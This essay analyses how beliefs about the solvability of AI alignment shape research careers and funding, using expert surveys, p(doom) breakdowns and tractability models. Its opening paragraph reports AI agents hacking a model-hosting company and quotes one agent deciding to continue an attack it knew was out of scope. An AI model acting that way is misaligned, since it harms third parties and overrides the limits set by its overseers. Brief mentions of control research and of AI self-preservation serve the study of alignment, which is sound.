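# How beliefs about whether AI alignment can be solved affect who works on it and who funds it

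## What it means to call alignment solvable

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers and users intend. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want. In 2026, for example, AI agents built by OpenAI spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, investigated and classed the episode as misalignment. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes one agent's written reasoning that the attack was "outside intended scope", but that they should continue because the task was impossible and the other agents were doing it.

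People who work on alignment and people who fund it disagree widely about whether it can be solved. Whether their views affect who joins the field, what researchers work on and where the money goes is a separate question from whether the views are right. Answering it requires being clear about what the views are.

### The work and who pays for it

The most common kind of alignment research adjusts a model's behaviour in training. People, or other models following written principles, judge which of two answers is better, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a trained model. Evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves. Researchers on "control" assume that a model is working against its developers and design checks to get useful work out of it anyway. A smaller group works on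 mathematical and conceptual questions, such as what it means for a system to have a goal. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, teams inside the big AI companies do most of the training work and also make the models useful to customers. This blurs the line between alignment and ordinary product work, which affects any count of who has entered the field.

The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts technical AI safety, which is somewhat broader than alignment, at about 600 full-time equivalents in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have alignment teams, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI also work on the problem, as do university groups. The British government's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, according to its page for *The Alignment Project*.

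Apart from companies, which pay their own teams, the largest sums come from philanthropy, above all from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gives away mainly the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists twelve other funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $850 million, though much of that figure is guesswork and some of the money is counted twice. Coefficient Giving thus supplies roughly half of the listed money, and a typical grant there now needs active sign-off from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. If beliefs about solvability affect funding, the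 beliefs of a few dozen people could be enough to change it.

Governments and companies also pool money. The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. Its backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies, Anthropic and Microsoft. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, according to its announcement, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects will receive up to $165,000 a year.

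### What would count as a solution

People use the word "alignment" to mean different things. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) define it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. They add that current work tends to focus on behaviour, and that other authors use definitions that are not equivalent. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies one conception in which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. Anyone who holds that view will find alignment very solvable, since every improvement in a commercial product counts as progress on it.

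Großmann applies a much stricter standard. He grants that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, but denies that anyone can guarantee alignment across whatever situations a system meets after release. He cites a proof that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system has a given alignment property over all possible inputs. The proof rules out a checking procedure that works on every system, but it doesn't stop engineers from building one particular system and showing that it is safe, just as programmers prove things about individual programs although no procedure can do this for every program. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results. Independently of them, he also argues that human values conflict and change, and that systems that are each aligned can still do harm together.

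Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". His main evidence is that Anthropic's models improved markedly during 2025 on automated audits, in which one AI model tries to draw another into misbehaving and a third grades the result. But Leike also thinks researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models do. He expects that many current methods will no longer work the same way once people can't, and he calls that problem unsolved. He proposes the more modest goal of building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people can trust to do it, then letting it help with the rest. Leike and Großmann disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Großmann doubts a permanent general guarantee, while Leike thinks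 a next step is within reach.

### Five beliefs under one name

Suppose everyone settled on a single target. "Optimism about alignment" could still mean any of the following.

1. A solution exists.
2. Someone will find it in time, before dangerous systems arrive.
3. Added effort would help.
4. I personally could help.
5. Others will solve it without me.

The belief that added effort would help is a belief about tractability, meaning how much progress an extra unit of money or work produces. People can easily confuse it with other beliefs about whether alignment can be solved, which lead to quite different decisions.

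Ruth is a statistician who prices flood insurance. A funder has offered her a year's grant to retrain in interpretability. At first she thinks that a solution to alignment exists, the field has a fair chance of finding it in time, more people would improve that chance, she would be good at the work, and nobody else is about to do the work she would do. She takes the grant. We can now change one belief at a time, keeping the others fixed as far as possible.

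If Ruth decides that no general solution exists, she has no reason to spend her life looking for one. She may still enter the field to work on catching failures as they occur, or on the laws and institutions on which Großmann thinks much of AI safety must depend. If she thinks a solution exists but is twenty years away, and that dangerous systems are only five years away, a year of retraining will seem like a long time. She might campaign for slower AI development instead, or work on a stopgap that would help soon.

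Suppose instead Ruth concludes that more effort would achieve nothing, perhaps because progress depends on access to models that only the companies have. Then she has no reason to work on alignment or donate to it, and she stays in insurance. If she thinks more effort would help but her own work wouldn't, she can stay in her job and donate part of her salary, so the field gains a donor instead of a researcher. If she comes to believe that others will solve the problem anyway, she becomes more hopeful about the world but less inclined to join the field. She can then turn the grant down without guilt, or take it and look for a problem the others have missed.

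Real people differ in these ways too. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that safe, aligned AI is possible but that nobody will get it without regulation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, fears there is too little time to learn from mistakes. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

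A single probability can't convey all this. Researchers often state a p(doom), their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate for extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Greenblatt has written that the risk from misalignment could fall to 7%. These figures are similar, but Dalrymple assumes no further progress on alignment, while Greenblatt assumes international coordination and heavy investment in safety. By Dalrymple's estimate, more alignment work could reduce the risk by at most eight percentage points. Greenblatt's figure doesn't measure the risk without that effort, which he plainly thinks would be higher.

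### What else could explain the outcomes

Beliefs about whether alignment can be solved might affect funding, who starts or leaves alignment work, and which problems people already in the field choose. Each of these also has other causes, most of which have been strong lately.

Someone who joined the field in 2026 may have come to think alignment more solvable, but she may also have come to think that powerful AI would arrive sooner, which is a belief about urgency, or she may have found a job. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to consider higher salaries, and BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers up to $200,000 to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Prestige can also draw people. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that will encourage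 top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A mathematician who follows him there may have no view on whether alignment can be solved.

Researchers' beliefs are harder to infer from the problems they choose. For 2025, Arb Research lists 44 outputs on sparse coding, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, and 10 on agent foundations, a branch of alignment theory. This could mean that researchers have lost faith in theory, but it could also mean that experiments on existing models yield papers faster, or that employers hire for them. Arb's reviewers acknowledge that they mostly capture problems people can already write a paper on, so the count favours experiments.

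Coefficient Giving says it is in a hurry to fund this work because transformative AI may come within a few years and many new donors may be on the way, so organisations should start growing now. Neither reason is that alignment looks easier. Coefficient Giving also says it keeps finding many opportunities it is excited about, which comes close to a belief that money would help. But it names its own staff time as the main limit on its impact, so it could give more simply because it has hired more grantmakers.

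AI progress is the most difficult rival explanation, because it changes both beliefs about whether alignment can be solved and decisions to work on it or fund it. Better models give researchers more to experiment on, but they also bring the danger closer. They may also behave better. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models that become more aligned as they become more capable, though not fast enough to match the higher stakes. Someone who accepts that picture could become both more hopeful and more alarmed. If she then joins the field, she may have done so only because of the alarm.

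### The competing hypotheses

The simplest hypothesis is that pessimism repels people. *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood*, an online essay by a self-described optimist, argues that people tired of crises will ignore one they can't avert. According to the essay, they will take alignment seriously only if they believe that the chance of doom is above 5% if nobody acts and below 95% if somebody does. The psychology is plausible, but the thresholds are not a good guide to when action makes sense, because that depends on the gap between the two probabilities. Someone who puts doom at 50% either way passes both tests but has no reason to act. Someone who puts it at 99% without action and 96% with it fails the second test, yet raising the chance of human survival by three percentage points would be worth a great deal. If the hypothesis is right, surveys of researchers would also suffer from a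 selection effect. People who despaired would have left the field or never joined, so the researchers who remain would look hopeful even if nobody had changed their mind.

The opposing hypothesis is that pessimism draws people into alignment work. Many people take an interest in alignment because of the danger, and a conscientious person has more reason to work on a problem that looks likely to go badly by default than on one that will probably be fine. Pessimism may also redirect people already in the field. A commenter on the same essay argued that persuading a researcher to drop a doomed approach frees them for a better one, while admitting that a few might be discouraged "to the point of quitting". On this view, pessimism about particular methods changes what researchers work on far more often than it drives them out of the field.

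Optimism might attract people to alignment work, because few want to spend a career on a hopeless problem and because visible progress suggests that another person's work will help too. Leike's essay gives such people a reason to join the field, which is that the problem looks solvable but still has to be solved. A funder could reason the same way about giving more money.

Optimism might also make people leave the field. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of FAR.AI, told Transformer that he quit his AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he argues that existing tools will probably suffice and that people should turn to other problems, including animal suffering and the welfare of digital minds. But according to his mentor profile at MATS, a training programme for new researchers, he supervises work on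 cooperation between AI systems and on the alignment of future models. Whether he left the field or changed problems within it depends on how broadly the field is defined.

The last hypothesis is that beliefs merely follow money and jobs. Garriga-Alonso notes that people who work on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger, since their jobs and self-importance depend on it. An employee of an AI company can have the opposite incentive, to find that alignment is going well. These incentives don't show that anyone's stated view is wrong or insincere, but they do mean we can learn little from a correlation between hope and employment until we know which came first.

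Timing gives limited evidence of whether beliefs about tractability influence these choices. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a table of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, traces how research directions began and spread. It finds that money and research attention rarely arrive together, and that one tends to follow the other by years. When money came first, researchers may have gone where the jobs were and found reasons for the work afterwards. In other cases, funders may have waited until existing research looked promising, which would mean that a belief about tractability partly influenced where the money went.

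## How solvable researchers think alignment is

To tell whether a belief came before a grant or a career move, we need a record of what people believed and when. None of the main surveys asks researchers directly whether alignment can be solved. They ask how hard the problem is, whether the field is on track, or how likely a catastrophe is, and the answers combine several of the beliefs that Ruth, the insurance statistician, had to separate.

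### Machine-learning researchers

The longest record comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In 2016 it wrote to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences and got 352 replies, which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with authors from the same conferences, and in October 2023 with authors from six publication venues.

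Each time, respondents read a passage in which Stuart Russell argues that an AI system's goals may not match human values, and that a capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources whatever its task. He adds that a system that optimises for the wrong thing will often push whatever its designers left out to an extreme. As with King Midas, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Respondents then rated how important this problem is and, compared with other problems in AI, how valuable it is to work on today and how hard it is.

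The table combines "harder" with "much harder" and treats the value ratings the same way. The later figures come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

| Year | Replies | Response rate | Harder than other AI problems | More valuable to work on today | Less valuable to work on today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 33% | 8% | 63% |
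| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 57% | 27% | 40% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 57% | 31% | 30% |

AI Impacts puts most questions to a random subset of respondents, so only about 1,300 people rated the problem in 2023.

Respondents' ratings of how hard the problem is and how valuable it is to work on rose together. This is weak evidence against the simplest version of the idea that pessimism repels people, which is that researchers who think a problem is hard also think it pointless to work on. The evidence is weak partly because the totals don't show whether the people who found alignment harder were the same people who found it more valuable to work on. The share of respondents who put Russell's problem in one of the top two categories of importance also rose, from 39% in 2016 to 54% in 2023, which could have raised the value ratings even if growing pessimism was lowering them.

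The comparison "harder than other problems in AI" is also difficult to interpret because the other problems change. A researcher who saw machine translation improve dramatically between 2016 and 2022 might move alignment from "as hard" to "harder" without becoming any less confident that someone will solve it. A hard problem can still be tractable if hardly anyone has worked on it, because the first few good people may make a lot of progress.

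The question about value comes closer to measuring tractability, but the answers also depend on importance and timing. In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Many of the 63% who thought alignment less valuable to work on "today" may have thought it was too early. By 2023 the forecast date for a 50% chance had moved up to 2047.

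*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 70% of respondents thought society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does, up from 48% in 2016. Yet only 31% thought alignment was more valuable to work on than other AI problems. These answers are compatible, partly because "AI safety research" here includes policy work and, for some respondents, work on biased models. Researchers can also believe that a neglected area deserves more attention and still think their own area is worth their time. The 31% figure is more relevant to who enters the field.

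The change between 2016 and 2022 could have happened without anyone changing their mind, because different people had joined the conferences by then. In 2022 AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey, so that it could compare the same people's answers over time, but the totals it published that August don't separate their answers from those of other respondents. Expanding the survey to six venues in 2023 seems to have affected the results less. Where Grace and colleagues checked, authors from the original two conferences held much the same opinions as the full sample.

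Five out of six people who received the 2023 survey didn't answer it. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey at all, and would have answered differently if they had. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods (Grace, 2025) gives good reasons to doubt this. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. The stronger evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else, so people motivated by concern about AI can't be producing that number. This comparison covers only extinction, though, and the difficulty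 ratings could still depend on who replied.

### People who work on AI risk

Most machine-learning authors will never consider a career in alignment, but *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) covers people who already worked on long-term AI risk. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for alignment theory, sent two questions to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university centres, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been because humanity didn't do enough technical AI safety research. He also asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

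The first question is unusual because it is about what effort would achieve. Bensinger told respondents to compare our future with that of an otherwise similar world that made a gigantic effort. One example was ten thousand top researchers doing the equivalent of 200 years' work before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks. The median answer was 20%, against 30% for the second question. The typical respondent therefore thought that enough research could remove a substantial risk.

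The individual answers are more revealing than the medians. One respondent answered 20% and 90%, explaining that technical research was necessary but that the world also needed a far broader effort. Another answered 80% and 70%, and so thought a shortage of research was four times as likely to ruin the future as the first respondent did. If we had only the second figures, we would miss this difference and call both of them pessimists, with the first the gloomier.

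A respondent who answered 26% and 66% gave several reasons for the gap. Whoever builds the first transformative system might apply a known solution badly or not at all. Alignment might always make systems less capable, in which case competition would favour unsafe ones. Solving alignment might also be impossible. All of these possibilities raise the estimate of risk, but only the last means that no solution exists.

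For someone choosing a job, tractability means how much one more person's work would help, and even Bensinger's first question doesn't measure that. A respondent could think that ten thousand people working for two centuries would make the world safe and still think that one more person working for five years would make no difference.

In 2017, Bensinger guessed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put more than a 10% chance on humanity failing to solve a technical safety problem, with drastic and permanent consequences. In 2021, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) answered his first question with a probability above 10%. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but conceded that the result cast some doubt on his original claim.

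AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research programme, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024 (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). Respondents generally disagreed that alignment research is on track to solve alignment. They also didn't think that current research covered the plausible approaches well.

The "on track" question is whether someone will find a solution in time if things go on as they are. A researcher can answer no because they think the problem is intractable, or because they think it is tractable but far too few people are working on it. The survey's most quotable result doesn't distinguish between these reasons, even though the first would lead a researcher to advise Ruth to stay in insurance and the second to advise her to retrain quickly.

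Berg and colleagues take the result as a reason to pursue neglected approaches, which is what AE Studio does, but their respondents didn't obviously agree. They were most excited about evaluations and interpretability, then about methods for correcting and training existing models, then about getting AI to solve alignment. They were least excited about theoretical work, where Berg and colleagues expect most neglected approaches to fall. Researchers may be wrong about which areas are promising, but then it's hard to see why we should trust their view that the field is off track.

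Respondents predicted their community's ranking of these areas very well, but they were worse at predicting when it expected AGI. Most didn't expect AGI within five years but thought that most of their colleagues did. They also expected colleagues to see alignment work as incompatible with making AI more capable, when most saw no such conflict. A newcomer who learned the field's views from its members would have been misled about how soon most of them expected AGI, even while getting a fair idea of which research areas they favored.

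### Who ends up in the sample

AE Studio found virtually all its respondents by posting on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of discussing AI risk. As an incentive, it donated $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible reply. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more. They were real researchers, and 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation. But researchers at big companies who never read LessWrong were unlikely to hear about the survey, and people who had given up on alignment had little reason to answer it.

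Even a well-run survey of people currently in the field misses those who left in despair and those who left because they expected others to solve the problem. Opinion inside the field will therefore look more moderate than opinion among everyone who ever considered working on it. We can't tell whether the average is too optimistic or too pessimistic without knowing how many people left for each reason.

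Bensinger contacted people through their employers instead of through a forum, but he warned that their views may still have affected whether they replied, and that some knew he thought the risk was high. The one check he could make was mildly reassuring, since MIRI staff made up about 15% of the people he contacted and a slightly larger share, 19%, of the respondents who named an employer.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives some idea of how much recruitment can affect survey results. The organisers of an event at Harvard University asked the audience a question adapted from AI Impacts, on the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Before the event, the median answer fell between 40% and 60%, while the machine-learning researchers AI Impacts surveyed had given a median of 5%. Other differences may explain part of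 the gap, since the Harvard question offered ranges instead of a blank space, was worded slightly differently, and was asked after more than two further years of AI progress. But people who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are probably also more worried about it than people who have published a machine-learning paper. Surveys that recruit through alignment forums have a similar self-selection problem.

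### Thinking there is nothing to solve

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to explain these differences. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and only 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship in Cambridge where Field did the work. The averages for safety researchers therefore come from about ten people at most.

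Respondents rated nine statements, which did not include the claim that alignment can be solved. The answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw it as an agent that might resist control. Overall, 35% agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers rated this statement 1.3 on average, and academics rated it 2.9.

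People who think we can always turn an AI off may sound optimistic about alignment, but that is because they don't see much of a problem, which is different from thinking the problem is tractable. News that alignment research is making progress gives them no reason to join it, though it might persuade worried people who had assumed that nothing could be done.

A third of respondents had at most heard of "the AI alignment problem", and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of -0.23). Some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity, as Field suggests, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about alignment, and a survey taken at one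 moment can't show which came first.

In a small experiment, Field randomly gave each respondent one of four texts: an argument by Russell, Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a vivid picture of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned, but Field found no significant effect and concludes that people's worldviews are robust.

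The experiment can't support a conclusion that strong. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed a useful effect. The texts also differed mainly in their claims about danger. None of the comparisons tested how researchers respond to being told that alignment is more or less solvable than they thought.

### Answers that events have overtaken

Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, and 27 to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). Forecasts like these are now only of historical interest, and we should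 be wary of any opinion about alignment that depended on them. Someone who thought in 2023 that there were decades left to solve alignment had a good reason for optimism, but that reason has since disappeared.

News outlets also sometimes report old survey answers as new. In October 2025, PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* (2025) said researchers had released a survey "this month", but they had collected the answers two years earlier. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, and Grace described its results in her FAQ as "coming soon".

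AE Studio's respondents answered in 2024, before the 2025 improvements in automated audits that Jan Leike cites as evidence that alignment looks solvable. Some of them may have changed their minds since, and many people now in the field weren't in it then. Their view that research was not on track shouldn't be quoted as the field's opinion in 2026.

The age of AI Impacts' survey is an advantage for some purposes. Its difficulty ratings were collected before Coefficient Giving doubled its spending on AI safety between 2024 and 2025, so that growth can't have caused them. But the ratings come from published machine-learning researchers in general, few of whom decide where philanthropic money goes.

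### Why p(doom) is a poor measure

Newer surveys often concern the size of risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for example, drew on 272 international experts. It's tempting to use estimates of risk as a measure of how solvable people think alignment is, with a high p(doom) counting as pessimism. To see what goes wrong, take only catastrophes that come from misaligned AI, and break the probability up:

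p(doom) = P(someone builds dangerous AI) × P(nobody has a working solution in time, if they do) × P(catastrophe, if nobody has one)

Two researchers can give the same p(doom) but disagree about whether alignment is likely to be solved. Suppose Ruth asks two researchers for their p(doom) before deciding about her grant, and both say 20%. For simplicity, both assume that catastrophe is certain if someone builds dangerous AI without knowing how to align it. The first thinks there is a 25% chance that anyone builds dangerous AI in her lifetime, and an 80% chance that nobody will know how to align it if they do. The second is certain that someone will build it, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that nobody will know how to align it.

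Timing and expected effort also affect p(doom) through the middle term. If Ruth persuades the second researcher that dangerous AI is coming in three years instead of fifteen, the researcher's p(doom) will go up, even though the problem hasn't become harder. The researcher may say 20% only because she assumes that thousands of people like Ruth will join the field, and would say 60% otherwise. Or she may think it would be 20% whatever Ruth and everybody else did. Tractability is how much effort would change the probability, which can't be measured by a single estimate.

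In AI Impacts' surveys, p(doom) was a poor proxy for how difficult respondents thought alignment was. The median chance they gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from advanced AI was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the share who thought alignment harder than other AI problems rose from 33% in 2016 to 57% in 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, but the share who thought alignment harder did not change.

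The estimates are also unreliable. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents for the chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, and the median was 5%. It asked others for the chance that this happens because humans can't control AI, and the median was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so the discrepancy could be due to chance, but the same thing had happened in 2022. The public's answers can vary far more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) describes an earlier study by the same institute, in which the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. The median was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of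 being struck by lightning.

It would be better to ask people for two probabilities, one assuming that alignment research stays at its present size and one assuming that it doubles next year. The difference would roughly measure how tractable they think alignment is. Some recent polls are moving in this direction. CaML, a research group that polls a panel of 15 alignment researchers and readers of an online forum, asks in some of its questions where the next dollar would do most good, and tells respondents that this is different from which area matters more. One reader objected that many of the other questions were so vague that he could strongly disagree or strongly agree depending on the definitions. He wanted CaML to make them precise enough for a forecasting site. CaML replied that fewer people may be willing to answer questions that are defined more carefully.

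## How much a belief about difficulty should change where effort goes

CaML's question about where the next dollar would do most good is typical of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find the uses of money and time that help others most. Many funders of alignment research and many career advisers in the field reason this way. Their methods let us calculate how much Ruth's decision about her grant should change when she changes her mind about how hard alignment is. The decision should often change less than she might expect, but a few beliefs matter a great deal.

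### Three factors

The usual starting point is a formula that Coefficient Giving devised for comparing problems. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, written for people choosing a career, breaks down the good done by an extra dollar like this:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

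The first fraction is the problem's importance, the second its tractability and the third its neglectedness. An extra $1 million increases a $10 million field by 10% but a $1 billion field by only 0.1%, so it achieves more where less has been spent. The formula is true by definition because the middle terms cancel. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that nobody can use it to work out what more work would achieve without assuming how progress depends on effort.

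To estimate tractability, 80,000 Hours asks what share of the remaining problem we would expect to solve by doubling the work on it. Its advisers used to score this qualitatively. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* gives 10–100% for a problem where progress is easy and 1% for one where it is slow. A 10% chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as certainty of solving a tenth of it, so for alignment we can read the share as the probability that doubling the work would solve the problem.

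If doubling a field of 600 people would solve 10% of a problem, each newcomer would solve a sixtieth of 1% on average. If the problem is a 10% chance that everyone dies, each newcomer would save more than 100,000 lives in expectation. Someone who thought alignment was ten times less tractable would still estimate more than 10,000. This is why effective altruists can be pessimistic about alignment and still recommend working on it. 80,000 Hours warns readers to take such results with "a lot of salt", and doubts that problems differ as much as its scores imply.

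Beliefs about how hard a problem is also affect how neglected it is. 80,000 Hours uses ageing as an example of a huge problem with few institutes working on its causes, partly because many scientists think it is too hard. Their pessimism keeps people away, which makes the problem more neglected and so more attractive to anyone who disagrees. If the scientists are right, though, the shortage of researchers is not a good reason to work on it.

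### Why middling odds favour more work

One common assumption is that effort adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of success, which is the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An even chance has log-odds of 0, a 90% chance about 2.2 and a 99% chance about 4.6. Adding 0.1 improves the odds by about a tenth, wherever they started. If b is the log-odds without extra effort, and each unit of effort E adds α, the chance of success is

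p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + αE))

The slope of this curve is αp(1 − p), so for a small push

gain in probability ≈ p(1 − p) × added log-odds

Suppose a research programme would add 0.1 to the log-odds of solving alignment.

| Chance of success without the programme | Gain from the programme |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.5 percentage points |
| 90% | 0.9 percentage points |
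| 99% | 0.1 percentage points |

The programme is worth about 25 times as much to someone who thinks the odds are even as to someone who puts them at 1% or 99%. Strong pessimists and strong optimists therefore both have reason to work on something else, as long as the alternative is important enough. Milder changes of mind matter much less. If Ruth's estimate falls from 50% to 10%, she will probably feel that she has gone from hope to gloom, but the programme loses less than two thirds of its value. (If she used log-odds as her measure of success, as Yudkowsky does when he talks about humanity's dignity, it would lose nothing.)

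The optimist and the pessimist leave alignment work for different reasons. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), which sets out this model, compares raising the chance of success from 80% to 90% with raising it from 98% to 99%. Each solves half of the remaining problem, so the two are equally tractable if they take the same percentage increase in effort, but the first adds ten times as much to the chance of success. An optimist may therefore think alignment is extremely tractable and still leave because so little of the problem remains. The pessimist leaves because she doesn't expect her work to solve much of it. If we knew only how tractable each of them thought alignment was, we might not guess that both had left.

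Two people with the same estimate can also have very different reasons to act. Forethought gives the example of lobbying for a bill that seems to have an even chance of passing. If the councillors are undecided, a campaign could easily sway the vote. If they will all follow the mayor, who has already decided but hasn't told you which way, it probably won't. In the model, uncertainty about the true odds lowers the expected gain:

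expected gain ≈ [m(1 − m) − v] × added log-odds

m is the average of the possible chances and v is their variance, a measure of how widely they spread. If Ruth is sure that the true chance of solving alignment is 50%, the programme adds 2.5 percentage points. If she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, it adds only 0.1 points, although she would say "50%" in both cases.

Few people's uncertainty is that extreme. The Jeffreys prior, a standard way of representing ignorance about a probability, puts a lot of weight near 0% and 100%, but it only halves the gain, to 1.25 percentage points. Forethought applied the model to humanity's chance of reaching a very good future if it survives, and found that wide uncertainty cut the expected gain by about 60%. The essay's author was struck by how small these reductions are, and they are small compared with the thousandfold differences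 in neglectedness that 80,000 Hours finds between some problems.

### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

The logistic model starts from an estimate of the odds. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in essays on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, asks what we can say when we know almost nothing about how hard a problem is. He assumes that each problem takes a fixed amount of effort to solve, that any smaller amount solves none of it, and that people don't know the required amount in advance, even to the nearest power of ten.

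To represent this, he spreads belief evenly over the logarithm of the difficulty, between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. The chance of success by the time people have put in z is then

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose alignment will take between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years, and each doubling of total effort within that range is equally likely to be the one that solves it. The range spans about ten doublings, so each adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years helps as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000, even though the second step takes 500 times as much work.

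Dividing a field's chance of success by the number of people in it is therefore the wrong way to calculate one person's contribution. A reader of *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* objected to this calculation, arguing that 500 alignment researchers would have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would. In our example, 500 researcher-years give a 23% chance of success and 1,000 give 33%.

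Cotton-Barratt shows that a version of the three-factor formula follows from this model. Tractability becomes p / ln(y/z), where z is the effort so far and p is the chance of success by the time total effort reaches y. Because of the logarithm, even large mistakes about difficulty have a limited effect on the estimate. For nuclear fusion, he supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year on research, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is an even chance of success by the time people have spent 100 times as much as they have so far. Each dollar then returns about $22. If an even chance required 10,000 times as much instead, each dollar would still return about $11, so this hundredfold error has the same effect as halving p.

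Likewise, Ruth should be more discouraged if she comes to believe that alignment almost certainly has no solution than if she learns that it needs a hundred times more work than she thought.

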